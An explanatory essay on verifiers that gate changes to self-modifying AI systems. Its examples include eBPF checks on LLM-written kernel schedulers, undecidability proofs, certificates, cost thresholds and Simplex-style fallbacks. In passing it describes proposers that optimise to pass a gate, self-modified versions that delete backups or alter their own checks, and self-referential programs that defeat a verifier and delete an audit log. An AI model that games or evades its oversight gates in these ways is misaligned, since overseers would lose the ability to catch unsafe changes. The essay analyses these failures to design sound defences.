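# Sound but incomplete verifiers for self-modifying systems: accepting false rejections to avoid false approvals

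## What the verifier decides, and the two errors it can make

A self-modifying system can change its own code, parameters or decision rules, or replace itself with a successor. One way to keep this process safe is to install only the changes approved by a verifier, a procedure that always answers by either approving or rejecting a proposed change. Approving an unsafe change is a false approval, and rejecting a safe one is a false rejection. A verifier is sound if it makes no false approvals and complete if it makes no false rejections. Designers who want soundness generally accept incompleteness, partly because no procedure that always answers can have both properties for programs in general, and partly because they judge false approvals to be worse.

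The Linux kernel offers a working example. Its scheduler determines which task runs on which processor and for how long, and since version 6.12 the sched_ext framework has let users load a different scheduler while the kernel is running. The new scheduler includes a program in eBPF, a restricted instruction format for code that runs inside the kernel. In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) used agents built on a large language model to profile the machine's workload and submit a scheduler to suit it. The agents' work needs to be checked. When the researchers asked the coding agent Claude Code for a simple first-in-first-out scheduler without using their framework, one attempt in three succeeded, and the agent could have crashed the machine while testing. The kernel's eBPF verifier therefore examines each new scheduler before it takes over and either accepts or rejects it.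 If the verifier rejects it, the kernel keeps using the old scheduler.

The proposer is whatever produces candidate changes, whether a programmer, a search procedure or the system itself. The verifier's guarantee has to hold even if the proposer is careless or hostile.

The eBPF verifier checks a short list of properties. Nagarakatte (2024), in *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*, lists termination, the absence of illegal operations and safe access to kernel memory. A scheduler can satisfy all of these and still never run some task. Zheng and colleagues therefore add an analysis that looks for starvation and unfairness, then a trial in a small virtual machine, then a gradual rollout that reverts if performance drops. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *MorphSched*, which describes a later system of the same kind, write that a model told only to speed up one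 program may do so by starving the background tasks.

A policy is an exact statement of what counts as safe, and "safe" always means safe according to a stated policy. The eBPF verifier makes no error if it approves a scheduler that starves tasks, because its policy does not cover starvation. A policy can also require improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies gates that should approve an update only if it makes the system strictly better on some score, so even an update that changes nothing counts as a violation.

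### Two sets and two errors

Let S be the set of safe changes, meaning those that satisfy a given policy, and let A be the set of changes that a given verifier approves. The verifier is sound if every change it approves is safe (A ⊆ S), and complete if it approves every safe change (S ⊆ A). False approvals are changes in A but not in S, and false rejections are changes in S but not in A. Running out of time on a change counts as rejecting it, so the verifier either approves or rejects every change. If the verifier is sound but incomplete, A is a strict subset of S, and the system must do without the safe changes outside A. Bertrand Meyer, a software engineering professor, describes the same relationship in Communications of the ACM using "desirable" and "passed" cases.

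Both definitions cover every possible change. A verifier with no false approvals in its first ten thousand verdicts may still be unsound, because a change it would wrongly approve may not have come up yet. Showing that a verifier is sound therefore requires an argument about how it works.

In a hypothetical example, a system proposes 1,000 changes, of which 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe, and four gates each judge all of them. A gate's accuracy is the share of its 1,000 verdicts that are correct, and its acceptance rate is the share of the 900 safe changes that it approves.

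| Gate | Safe changes approved | False approvals | False rejections | Accuracy | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | 880 | 5 | 20 | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Sound verifier | 500 | 0 | 400 | 60.0% | 55.6% |
| Approve everything | 900 | 100 | 0 | 90.0% | 100% |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 900 | 10.0% | 0% |

The test suite is easily the most accurate gate, and even the gate that approves everything scores 30 points higher on accuracy than the sound verifier. Every mistake counts equally toward accuracy, and a pool of mostly safe proposals offers far more chances for false rejections than for false approvals. In a self-modifying system, a false rejection leaves the old code running, but a false approval installs unsafe code, which may then propose the next change. If the gate's purpose is to keep unsafe changes out, the relevant column is false approvals, where the test suite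 has 5 and the sound verifier has 0.

The 5 is also less reliable than it looks, because it describes one particular pool of proposals. Moser and colleagues point out that a proposer that can anticipate the gate can optimise for getting past it instead of for the intended goal. Such a proposer might fill the next thousand with changes like the five that got through. The sound verifier's 0 holds for any pool of proposals.

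A gate can be perfectly sound, however, simply by rejecting everything, just as it can be perfectly complete by approving everything. In Meyer's example, a bank could eliminate card fraud by declining every transaction. A claim of soundness therefore means little without an acceptance rate. The *SATE V Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, from the US standards institute NIST, test program-analysis tools that claim to be sound for both correctness and coverage. One incorrect finding disqualifies a tool. For at least one class of weakness in one test case, the tool must also produce findings for at least 60% of either the buggy places or the non-buggy places. A tool earns no credit for reporting no buffer overflows in a Java program, because the language itself prevents them. If each approval counts as a finding of "not buggy", the sound verifier in the table would fall just short of the 60% threshold.

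False rejections can also do harm beyond the changes they block. According to Zhang and colleagues, when the kernel repeatedly rejects a language model's scheduler, the model tends to add redundant conditions to satisfy the verifier, and these slow down code that runs at every switch between tasks. *AKTS* (Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh, 2026) avoids rejection at run time by passing a library of scheduling programs through the eBPF verifier once, at load time. The agent then only picks a program by its number, and switching programs takes a median of 920 nanoseconds. However, the agent can pick only programs already in the library.

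### Two meanings of "sound"

Most of these terms have the opposite meaning in the literature on bug-finding tools, where a positive verdict is a warning. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018), for example, uses "false positive" for a spurious warning and "false negative" for an error that the tool missed. An approval gate's positive verdict is an approval, so a false approval is a false positive and a false rejection is a false negative.

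| Event | Name in bug-finding | Name at an approval gate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code passes | false negative (missed error) | false positive (false approval) |
| Safe code fails | false positive (false alarm) | false negative (false rejection) |

The meaning of "sound" also varies. In the 2018 paper, a sound analysis covers at least all possible executions of a program in order to prove the absence of errors, so it may raise false alarms. *Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) presents a logic for proving that a reported bug is real, and there soundness means that the logic "never justifies a false alarm". Both usages are long established. *Outcome Logic* (2023) contrasts them: Hoare logic, the classic system for proving programs correct, has no false negatives, while incorrectness logic, a more recent system for proving that bugs can occur, has no false positives.

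Smaragdakis's *From Soundiness to Soundness* defines an analysis as sound if its claim implies the truth, and complete if the truth implies its claim. This definition applies to both bug detectors and verifiers, but their claims differ. A bug detector's claim is "this is a bug", so soundness rules out false alarms. A verifier's claim is "there are no bugs of this kind", so soundness rules out missed errors. A sound verifier is therefore a complete bug detector. Because it approves only safe programs, it rejects every unsafe one, and anyone who treats each rejection as a bug report will catch every bug, along with some false alarms.

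Meyer shows that the same mistake can be a failure of soundness or of completeness, depending on what the tool is used for. Suppose an analyser marks code as unreachable when the program can reach it. In a style checker this is a false alarm, a failure of completeness, but in a compiler that deletes unreachable code it is a failure of soundness, and the compiler will remove instructions that the program needs. Meyer concludes that people who analyse programs should stop using the terms "true positive" and "false negative".

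Approving a self-modification amounts to claiming that it satisfies the policy, so a verifier is sound if it makes no false approvals. A rejection means only that the verifier did not establish that the change is safe, so a verifier can reject 400 safe changes and still be sound. Similarly, the definition of soundness that NIST adopted requires every finding to be correct but does not require the tool to produce a finding for every place in the code.

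### Tests, classifiers and proofs

Many procedures can approve or reject a proposed modification. Moser and colleagues mention regression test suites, reward models and automated reviewers. These differ from a sound verifier in the basis for their approvals.

A test suite runs the changed program on some inputs and compares the results with what its writers expect. Møller and Schwartzbach note in *Static Program Analysis* that testing can reveal errors but cannot show their absence. Moine and colleagues give an example of an error that is hard to find by testing. Two threads share a stack, and each adds an item and then removes one. In a rare ordering of their steps, one thread's addition overwrites the other's, and one of them then finds the stack empty. On an eight-core machine, the fault often took more than a thousand runs to appear. A suite that ran the program a hundred times would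 probably have approved it.

Static analysis is reasoning about a program's behaviour without running it, and with the right kind of approximation it can cover all possible executions. The eBPF verifier does this by tracking a set of values each variable might have, such as a range, instead of one concrete value. Suppose a program takes a number x between 0 and 63, computes y = 63 − x, and reads entry x + y from a table with entries numbered 0 to 63. The read is safe because x + y is always 63. But an analysis that records only the ranges of x and y, both 0 to 63, computes a range of 0 to 126 for their sum and rejects the program. The approximation that causes this false rejection also makes approvals reliable, because if the whole range fits inside the table, no execution can read outside it. Soundness is a design goal of the eBPF verifier, along with precision and speed, but a bug in the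 verifier's own code can break it.

A learned classifier, such as a reward model (a neural network trained to score outputs as people would), bases its verdict on patterns in its training examples. Its error rate may be very low, but nothing in its construction rules out a high score for an unsafe change, and adding more classifiers does not rule it out either. Moine and colleagues write that the common practice of asking several language models to scrutinise a bug report "offers no guarantees".

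The strongest basis for approving a change is a formal proof, a finite series of steps in which each step is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. A proof checker is a program that mechanically tests whether each step of a given proof obeys the rules, and it stops when the proof ends. Finding a proof requires searching among infinitely many possible derivations, and if no proof exists, the search may never stop. A proof search without a time limit is therefore not a verifier, because it does not always give an answer. With a time limit it becomes one, but it rejects every safe change for which it finds no proof in time.

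Different parties can do the two tasks, and then only the checker needs to be trustworthy. Moine and colleagues could not see inside a language model to show that it never raises a false alarm, so they made it prove its bug reports. The model writes a derivation in Mizzle, and the proof assistant Rocq checks it. In their experiments, the model certified bugs that the researchers had planted, at an average cost of less than a dollar each. It also found and certified two previously unknown bugs in Saturn, an OCaml library of concurrent data structures. Those proofs establish that a program is faulty, whereas a gate for self-modifications would require a proof that the change satisfies the policy. Such a proof is a certificate, meaning evidence that the proposer attaches to a change for the verifier to check. If the certificate is flawed, the verifier rejects the change, however persuasive the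 proposer may be.

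## Why a verifier that always answers cannot be both sound and complete

The sound verifier in the earlier example rejected 400 of 900 safe changes. A better verifier might reject fewer, but if the changes can be arbitrary programs, no verifier can approve every safe one and reject every unsafe one. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation.

Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program does, such as returning an even number on every input, rather than properties of its text, such as having fewer than a hundred lines. If some programs have a behavioral property and others lack it, no procedure can take any program as input, always finish, and always answer correctly whether the program has that property. The lecture notes *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) state that if a computable property never distinguishes between programs that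 compute the same function, it holds for all programs or for none.

The theorem covers only the function from a program's inputs to its outputs. Many safety policies also concern what the program does while it runs, such as which parts of memory it writes to. A more direct argument covers both cases.

### A program that runs its own verifier

Let V be any verifier, and let the policy be that a program must never delete the machine's audit log. Someone now submits a program q with these instructions:

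1. Run V on the text of q.
2. If V approves, delete the audit log.
3. If V rejects, stop.

V always answers, so q always gets past the first step. If V approves q, q deletes the log, so the approval is false. If V rejects q, q stops without touching the log, so the rejection is false. A sound verifier must therefore reject q, and q is safe because of that rejection.

The argument applies to any V that is a computer program and always answers, whether it is a test suite, a neural network or a static analyser. Patching V does not help. A new verifier could recognise q and correctly approve it, but it would fail on another program that runs the new verifier on its own code. Rejecting q alone does little harm, since its proposer could submit a program that simply stops, and proposers can often rewrite a rejected program so that it passes. The argument assumes that the policy allows q to run V,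 which a policy that limits running time may not do.

The first instruction looks suspicious, because q has to contain its own text and more besides. Kleene's recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, removes the difficulty. For any program that a programmer could write if its own text were available to it, there is a real program that behaves in just that way. The construction uses a template with a blank in it. Call this template D:

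> Let x be the text "\_\_\_". Build a text t by writing x into the blank in x. Run V on t. If V approves t, delete the audit log. Otherwise stop.

Writing D into its own blank gives a program q. When q runs, x is D, so t is D with D written into its blank, which is q. The program stores one copy of the template and rebuilds its full text from that copy, so there is no infinite nesting.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues use the same construction against a hypothetical checker of AI systems. They point out that a program on an ordinary computer can copy its own code from memory. The preprint was followed by a version in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. The paper restates established theorems for AI and contains no experiments.

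*Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions* (2018) contains proofs of Kleene's and Rice's theorems that the proof assistant Lean has checked step by step. Its proof of Rice's theorem generalizes the argument about q. Given a supposed decision procedure for some property, the proof constructs a program that lacks the property if the procedure answers yes and has it if the procedure answers no. The undecidability of the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, then follows in a few lines.

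### Searching, tossing coins, hiding and remembering

In an October 2026 preprint, Moser and colleagues apply this reasoning to gates for self-improvement. They define a score J(p), which is 1 if program p stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. The gate receives the current program p and a candidate q, and should approve q exactly when J(q) > J(p). Theorem 1 is that no gate that always answers can do this for all pairs.

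This policy requires improvement, so an idle candidate violates it, and the candidate that defeats the gate must behave differently from the one above. It imitates a program that scores 0 if the gate approves it and one that scores 1 if the gate rejects it. The same proof works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and can take two different values, including success on a benchmark or expected reward in a simulated environment. Splitting the work among communicating agents makes no difference, because a single program can simulate them all. Moser and colleagues describe the techniques as classical and their application to update gates as new.

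A self-improving system may not need a verdict on every proposal, since finding one good proposal might be enough. Theorem 2 covers this case with a searcher, which receives the current program and the code of a generator of proposals. The searcher must return an improvement if the generator ever produces one, and otherwise report that it found none. No searcher that always finishes can do this either. Suppose the current program scores 0 and the generator always produces the same candidate q, which runs the searcher on this very generator. If the searcher returns q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the searcher reports that it found none, then q outputs 1, and the searcher has missed an improvement.

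These candidates work by predicting a verdict, but making the verdict random does not get around Theorem 1. Suppose a gate tosses coins and answers however they land. It approves each improvement with probability at least 2/3 and any other change with probability at most 1/3. For a given change, only finitely many sequences of tosses can occur before the gate answers. An ordinary program can run through all of them, compute the exact probability of approval, and approve the change if that probability is at least 1/2. This program would use no coins and make no errors, which contradicts Theorem 1, so no such gate can exist. A 1956 result that Moser and colleagues cite extends this conclusion to gates that answer with probability one but not necessarily on every sequence of tosses.

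Hiding the gate's code prevents the proposer from writing q, but q still exists and the gate still errs on it. Secrecy defends against a particular attacker, and it becomes less effective as the proposer learns from approvals, rejections and leaked transcripts. It is also most useful for unsound gates, because a proposer that learns to predict a sound gate learns only which changes it will approve, and all of those are safe.

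A gate with memory can change its behaviour after every query, but in any given state it acts as a fixed gate. Theorem 1 therefore still applies, although the candidate that the gate judges wrongly can change with its state.

The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not purely a computer program. Moser and colleagues treat this as a reason to ground decisions outside the automated loop, but it is not evidence that people would judge the difficult cases correctly.

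### Why certificates do not restore completeness

If the proposer has to attach a proof, the verifier no longer needs to work out for itself whether a change is safe. But even if a sound verifier allows proofs of any length, some safe changes have no proof that it would accept.

Suppose a program r goes through all possible certificates, shortest first, and runs the proof checker on each to see whether it proves that r never deletes the audit log. If r finds one that passes, it deletes the log, so any certificate that passed would prove something false. If the checker is sound, no certificate passes, and r searches forever without deleting the log. r is therefore safe, but no certificate can prove this to the checker.

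The last paragraph is itself a proof that r is safe, but this does not contradict its conclusion, because the proof assumes that the checker is sound. The checker's own rules cannot in general establish that assumption. This limit is related to Löb's theorem and matters most when the proposed change is to the verifier. Designers could add the assumption as a new axiom. The stronger checker would then accept a certificate for r, but not for a new program built in the same way.

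A second argument shows that infinitely many safe programs have no accepted certificate. An algorithm lists a set of programs if it eventually prints every member and never prints anything else. For a policy of the form "never reach a bad state", an algorithm can list the unsafe programs by running all programs on all inputs, a few steps at a time in rotation, and printing each program that reaches a bad state. Another algorithm can list the programs that have an accepted certificate by trying every pair of program and certificate in turn.

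No algorithm can list the safe programs. If one could, a verifier could run it alongside the algorithm that lists the unsafe programs and wait for the program in question to appear in one of the two lists. Every program would eventually appear, so this verifier would always answer and always be right, which is impossible. *Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions* gives machine-checked proofs of Post's theorem, which shows how to turn two such lists into a decision procedure, and of the undecidability of halting. Together these results establish that no algorithm can list the programs that never stop.

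The programs with accepted certificates are therefore only some of the safe ones, and infinitely many safe programs must lack a certificate. If only finitely many did, adding them by hand to the list of certified programs would give a complete list of safe programs.

Moser and colleagues use the same reasoning for improvement. To certify that an update raises the score from 0 to 1, a proposer has to show that the new program outputs 1 and that the old one never does. Running the new program shows the first, but the second may have no proof, so an unprovable fact about the program already installed can block the update. They apply this to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the rewrite raises its expected utility. The machine is sound by construction but misses infinitely many real improvements.

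Infinitely many safe programs lack certificates, but infinitely many have them, so these counts don't determine what share can be certified. Tools for proving that programs terminate show that the provable part can be useful. In *Proving Program Termination* (Communications of the ACM, May 2011), Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko wrote that such proofs are "not always impossible". They changed the halting problem so that a tool may answer "unknown" but must be right whenever it gives a definite answer, and they did not claim to have solved the original problem. A gate built on such a tool would treat "unknown" as a rejection.

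### Limits on time and on the kinds of change

Designers can also recover completeness by giving the verifier an easier property to check. In Theorem 3, Moser and colleagues replace J with a score that a program earns only if it outputs 1 within T steps. The searcher considers at most B proposals and allows the generator a fixed number of steps to produce each one. It runs each candidate for up to T steps and returns the first that scores higher than the current program. This search always finishes, and any candidate it returns raises the bounded score. If the generator produces all B proposals in time, the search also finds an improvement whenever one is among them. If T and the generator's limit are both a million steps and B is 100, the search simulates at most 201 million steps.

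The self-referring candidate runs out of time here. To flip the searcher's verdict, it has to run the searcher inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it reaches the limit before it outputs anything and scores 0. The limits can vary with the searcher's input, as long as the searcher can compute them from that input in advance.

However, the guarantee covers only the bounded score, and Moser and colleagues construct a series of approved updates that raises this score while the true score falls. Exhaustive checking can also require a great deal of computation. They extend Theorem 3 to agents that interact with an environment, provided that the environment is computable and the number of rounds is fixed, but the checker must then cover every possible history. With 10 possible observations per round and 20 rounds, there can be 10²⁰ histories.

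Finite memory makes questions about a real computer's behavior decidable in principle, but a question that is decidable only in this sense is no easier for a verifier than an undecidable one. In reply to the objection that undecidability never arises in practice, Melo and colleagues point out that a machine with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states, and that a second machine would have to be far larger to examine them all. A machine with 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ states.

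The other option is to restrict the language in which proposers write changes. Melo and colleagues emphasise that the theorems concern arbitrary programs. Designers can still build infinitely many systems that provably have some property, by starting from a finite set of components that have it and combining them in ways that preserve it. One of their examples is an image classifier whose last step forces its output to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the policy requires only this, and the only permitted self-modifications are new weights for the earlier layers. Every permitted change then satisfies the policy, and a gate that approves all of them is both sound and complete for that language. However, the system can't make any other kind of change. The scheduling agent that could only pick from a library of pre-checked programs was an extreme case of this restriction.

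Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that can be placed around any model that always halts. A judge function inspects each output and replaces unacceptable ones with a harmless default. The combined system's output therefore always satisfies the judge, but the filter requires extra computation and some answers are lost. The halting requirement is also easy to violate. A language model stops if its operator caps the number of tokens, but an agent that calls the model in a loop may run forever unless its designer caps the loop too.

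They go further and write that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable. That holds only if the set of possible inputs is also finite, as it is for a network that reads exactly L bits, where a checker could in principle try all 2^L inputs. It fails for a system that may receive inputs of any length. For example, a program could, on input n, simulate some other program for n steps and delete the audit log if the simulated program has stopped by then. It would halt on every input, but anyone who could always tell whether such a program ever deletes the log could solve the halting problem.

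### The claim that certification is impossible

A preprint from June 2026 draws a much stronger conclusion from Rice's theorem, that no algorithm can certify a generally capable, self-modifying system as lastingly safe. On this view, lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, which the preprint classes as narrow.

The preprint defines a general system as one that can carry out any computation. It defines self-modification as a procedure Φ that always finishes and turns each program into a successor whose behaviour depends only on the original program's behaviour. It also assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program which never answers is unsafe and has an unsafe successor. From these definitions and assumptions, it proves that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether Φ preserves its status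 as safe or unsafe. The proof, given in prose, correctly applies Rice's theorem, because keeping the same status under Φ is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

The theorem rules out a procedure that is right about all programs, but a sequence of successors contains only some programs. The theorem therefore does not support the preprint's next inference, that an algorithm can certify a whole sequence of successors only if their behaviour eventually stops changing.

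For example, suppose the policy requires a program to answer every input with a number and never to answer 3, and Φ replaces each program with one whose answers are larger by 2. A program that always answers 1 is safe, but its successor always answers 3 and is not. This Φ meets all the preprint's conditions, so no algorithm can determine for every program whether Φ preserves its status. If we start with the program that always answers 2, its successors answer 4, then 6, then 8, and their behaviour never stops changing. Yet a short proof shows that they are all safe, because adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and 3 is odd.

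The same method works for systems far more general than a program that counts in twos, including those that can run any program. Suppose each version of a system consists of an arbitrary inner program and a fixed outer layer that blocks every attempt to delete the audit log. Self-modification may replace the inner program with any other, but it may not change the layer. One proof about the layer then covers every future version, even though no algorithm can predict what every possible inner program will do. This works only for policies that such a layer can enforce. According to the preprint, its theorem need not apply if designers restrict Φ to a small set of permitted transformations, though the system would then lose some capacity for self-improvement. That conclusion is much weaker than a claim that certification is impossible.

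The preprint's other arguments also depend on the kind of verifier. It shows that a scheme which observes a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs, and approves whenever that behaviour looks right, can be fooled at every stage by a program that misbehaves on other inputs. This is a good argument against relying on test suites, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the program and demands a proof. The preprint also argues that schemes which reject some systems despite correct observed behaviour give no ground for trust, partly because they reject safe systems. But false rejections are no reason to doubt a sound verifier's approvals.

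The preprint also argues that only a supervisor as capable as the system could check it, and that each supervisor would therefore need another above it. A proof checker is a counterexample to that premise. It tests the steps of a proof that someone else has found, so it does not have to match the system's abilities, and it does not have to modify itself.

Every sound verifier that always answers rejects some safe change. But no safe change is rejected by all such verifiers, because for any given safe change, a verifier that approves only that change is sound. Undecidability rules out a single verifier that handles every program correctly, but it still allows verifiers that approve a great many particular changes, each with a valid proof.

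## Why a false approval is charged more than a false rejection

Anyone who uses a sound verifier gives up some safe changes to avoid false approvals. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Consider one change, which is unsafe with probability p on the available evidence. A false approval costs C_A, a false rejection costs C_R, and a correct decision costs nothing. Approving the change has an expected cost of p × C_A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_R. Approval is cheaper when p × C_A < (1 − p) × C_R, which rearranges to:

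p < C_R / (C_A + C_R)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this kind of threshold for any choice between two classes. Elkan points out that a bank can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The threshold depends only on how many times worse a false approval is than a false rejection, and the higher that ratio, the stronger the evidence of safety must be.

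| C_A ÷ C_R | Approve only if p is below | Safe precedents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 32 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 3 million |

The last column gives the number of similar changes that would all have to be safe to show with 95% confidence that p is below the threshold. If a share p of such changes were unsafe, the chance of drawing n safe ones in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ, so n must be large enough to bring this chance down to 5% at the threshold value of p.

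Current verifiers can fall far short of even the mildest of these thresholds. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports on a verifier that checked 229 retail tasks completed by language-model agents. It rejected 83 of the 137 invalid results and 16 of the 92 correct ones, so it approved 54 invalid results and 76 correct ones. About 42% of the results it approved were therefore invalid. Relying on its approval makes sense only if a false approval does less than about 1.4 times as much harm as a false rejection.

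However, the rule does not require p to be zero at any finite ratio. Even at a million to one, it approves a change with a one in two million chance of being unsafe. If C_A is infinite, the rule rejects every change, even one with a proof, because the proof checker might have a bug. Insisting on proof therefore needs some further reason.

One reason is that nobody can estimate p precisely enough, as the three million precedents suggest. Another is that precedents are informative only if the same source produces the next change in the same way, and a proposer that searches for whatever passes breaks that condition. A valid proof avoids both problems because it holds wherever the change came from. The remaining risk comes from faults in the checker or the policy, and more attempts by the proposer can increase it only if such a fault exists.

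The case for penalizing false approvals much more heavily than false rejections has four premises, each open to objection: a false approval may be irreversible, a rejection leaves a safe system running, the proposer can rework a rejected change and resubmit it, and enough useful changes can be proved safe.

### Undoing a false approval

After a self-modification, the new version may delete the copy of the old one, disable the mechanism for restoring it, or alter the checks that later changes have to pass. A single false approval could then cause harm for as long as the system runs, which makes C_A very large.

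The case for charging a false approval more is weaker when operators have saved the old version and can restore it. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, tested this on a simulated airline customer-service agent whose instructions an automated process rewrote. After they restored the saved instructions, the agent's outcomes matched the original ones on 95% of test tasks, the same rate as between two runs of the unchanged agent. They then hid the original instructions and had the automated process write its own undo. Its three attempts matched the original agent on 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, against 98% for two runs of the unchanged agent on the same tasks. Without a saved copy, an undo is a new change that must pass the same gate that approved the mistake, and in this experiment the gate rejected all three.

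Restoring a copy also doesn't undo harm that has already happened. When Wang and Qi ran three approved changes, the changes altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond the normal variation between runs. Tasks went from success to failure about as often as the reverse, so the average score barely moved. In a real deployment, any mistaken refunds and cancellations would have reached customers before anyone restored the copy.

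Someone also has to notice the fault. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studied edits that identify code by line number. When the file had shifted by one line, 99.1% of these edits corrupted it without producing an error.

Saved copies therefore make C_A much smaller for ordinary mistakes that operators notice quickly. Wang and Qi's rule lets a change go live without human approval if the platform has kept the old version and measured the verifier's reliability, but they exclude adversarial and misaligned agents. The case for treating a false approval as worse than a false rejection is strongest when a change can alter the backup, the restore mechanism or the verifier. Some designs try to prevent such changes. *SGM* (2025), a statistical version of the Gödel machine, does not let candidate changes rewrite its evaluator.

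### When the old version is unsafe

The threshold above relies on the assumption that rejecting an unsafe change does no harm, because the old version keeps running and is safe. This is the weakest of the four premises. The old version may have a known security hole that the rejected change would have repaired. It may also become unsafe without changing. For example, a program that is safe while only trusted staff can reach it may become unsafe once someone connects its machine to the internet. A gate that examines only proposed changes will not detect that the old version has become unsafe.

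In a thesis on updating safety-critical systems that cannot stop for maintenance, Mugarza Inchausti writes that an unpatched system remains vulnerable to attack and would then also count as unsafe. Existing gates do leave known faults in place when they reject changes. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a gate that tests an agent's proposed changes to its own behaviour by replaying earlier cases. Of 383 changes the gate rejected after replay, 211 improved on the failure that prompted them but made some protected behaviour worse. Approving those changes would have replaced one fault with another. The gate checked at most two protected cases in each round, so it may have missed other conflicts of this kind.

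Let H be the expected harm from leaving the old fault in place until the next chance to repair it. H should be added to the cost of every rejection, not only false ones, because rejecting a repair leaves the fault in place whether or not the repair was safe. Elkan makes a similar point about a published table of costs for bank loans. Refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid it, so both kinds of refusal should carry the same cost. The benefit C_R, unlike H, can count either as a loss from rejecting a safe change or as a gain from approving one, without affecting the threshold.

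The new threshold depends on what an unsafe repair would do to the hole:

- If it would leave the hole open, the system suffers H whether the gate approves or rejects it. The gate should approve when p < (C_R + H) / (C_A + C_R + H).
- If it would close the hole but violate the policy in some other way, as the 211 changes roughly did, rejecting it costs H and approving it costs C_A. The gate should approve when p < (C_R + H) / (C_A + C_R).

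Suppose that C_R is 1, C_A is 10,000 and H is 500. The threshold rises from 0.01% to about 5%, whether or not an unsafe repair closes the hole. A repair with a 2% chance of being unsafe is then worth installing, but a sound verifier will reject it if it arrives without a proof. If the open hole is as harmful as a false approval, so that H is also 10,000, the threshold is 50% when an unsafe repair leaves the hole open. If an unsafe repair closes the hole, the gate should approve every repair.

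A sound verifier's decision doesn't depend on H, so it can be the wrong check for urgent repairs. Designers could add an emergency route with weaker requirements, but a hostile proposer would then have a reason to create emergencies. Mugarza Inchausti's framework, Cetratus, runs a new version in quarantine and monitors it until there is enough evidence to trust it, and an auditor must also approve the update. This limits the damage from a bad patch, but the old version remains vulnerable in the meantime.

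### Safe fallbacks

The more general solution is to make H small by giving the system something safe to do after a rejection. Designs with strong guarantees usually assume such a fallback, and *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang et al., 2026) states the assumption explicitly. In its system, an untrusted AI drafts several control steps at a time, such as when to charge a battery. A trusted verifier checks each step against hard constraints, and a separate test limits how much the draft may cost. The system carries out the longest opening part of the draft that passes both, and otherwise uses a slower, trusted solver for the next step.

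The paper's first assumption is "A safe repair is always available," which means that in every state the system can reach, the solver returns an action that satisfies the constraints and passes the verifier. The safety proof then takes only a few lines, because every action the system carries out has passed the verifier, whether from the draft or the solver. Without the assumption, the verifier could reject the draft and leave the system with no safe action.

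With this arrangement, rejections mainly cause delay. One language model violated the battery constraints in 98% of episodes when acting directly and in none when acting through the gate. When an adversary knew the whole design, the gate rejected all of its drafts, so the system lost its speed advantage but violated no constraint. With a better source of drafts, the system scheduled power plants about three times as fast as the solver working alone, at 2.1% extra cost. All of these experiments supplied a trusted solver, so they show how little a system loses from a rejection when it has a safe fallback. The experiments didn't test how often real systems have such a fallback.

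The older model is the Simplex architecture for control systems. Crenshaw (2008) summarises Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* as a design that switches between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one. Sha (2008) explains the idea with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A fast but unverified program tries to sort a list. A small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct, regardless of who or what supplied the fast program, and a rejection only delays it.

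Falling back is harder in physical systems, because the fallback has to work from whatever state the system has reached. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the 747. Sha writes that the aircraft should stay within the simpler controller's stability envelope even while the sophisticated one is flying it. More generally, Simplex rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows the rest, even if nobody can show that they are correct. The fallback must also be unaffected by faults in the complex part, respond on time, and keep working under the faults that its designers planned for.

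Simplex was designed to allow changes to running systems. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes an upgrade in which the new component runs alongside the old one. The system monitors the new component's output without using it, waits for that output to settle, and only then switches over. If a coordinated switch of several components fails, the system can return to the old ones automatically. In a demonstration, audience members could rewrite the software that was balancing an inverted pendulum and insert any bugs they liked. According to Sha and colleagues, the audience's changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the same architecture to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

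In these designs, the fallback has its own requirements, and the previous version of a self-modifying system may not meet them. It may have the flaw that prompted the repair, or be unable to read data that the newer version has written. A physical failure can also change how a machine responds, so that a controller verified for the intact machine no longer keeps it stable. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the need to prove the fallback controller safe in advance. This allows more powerful fallbacks, but the system then depends on those checks.

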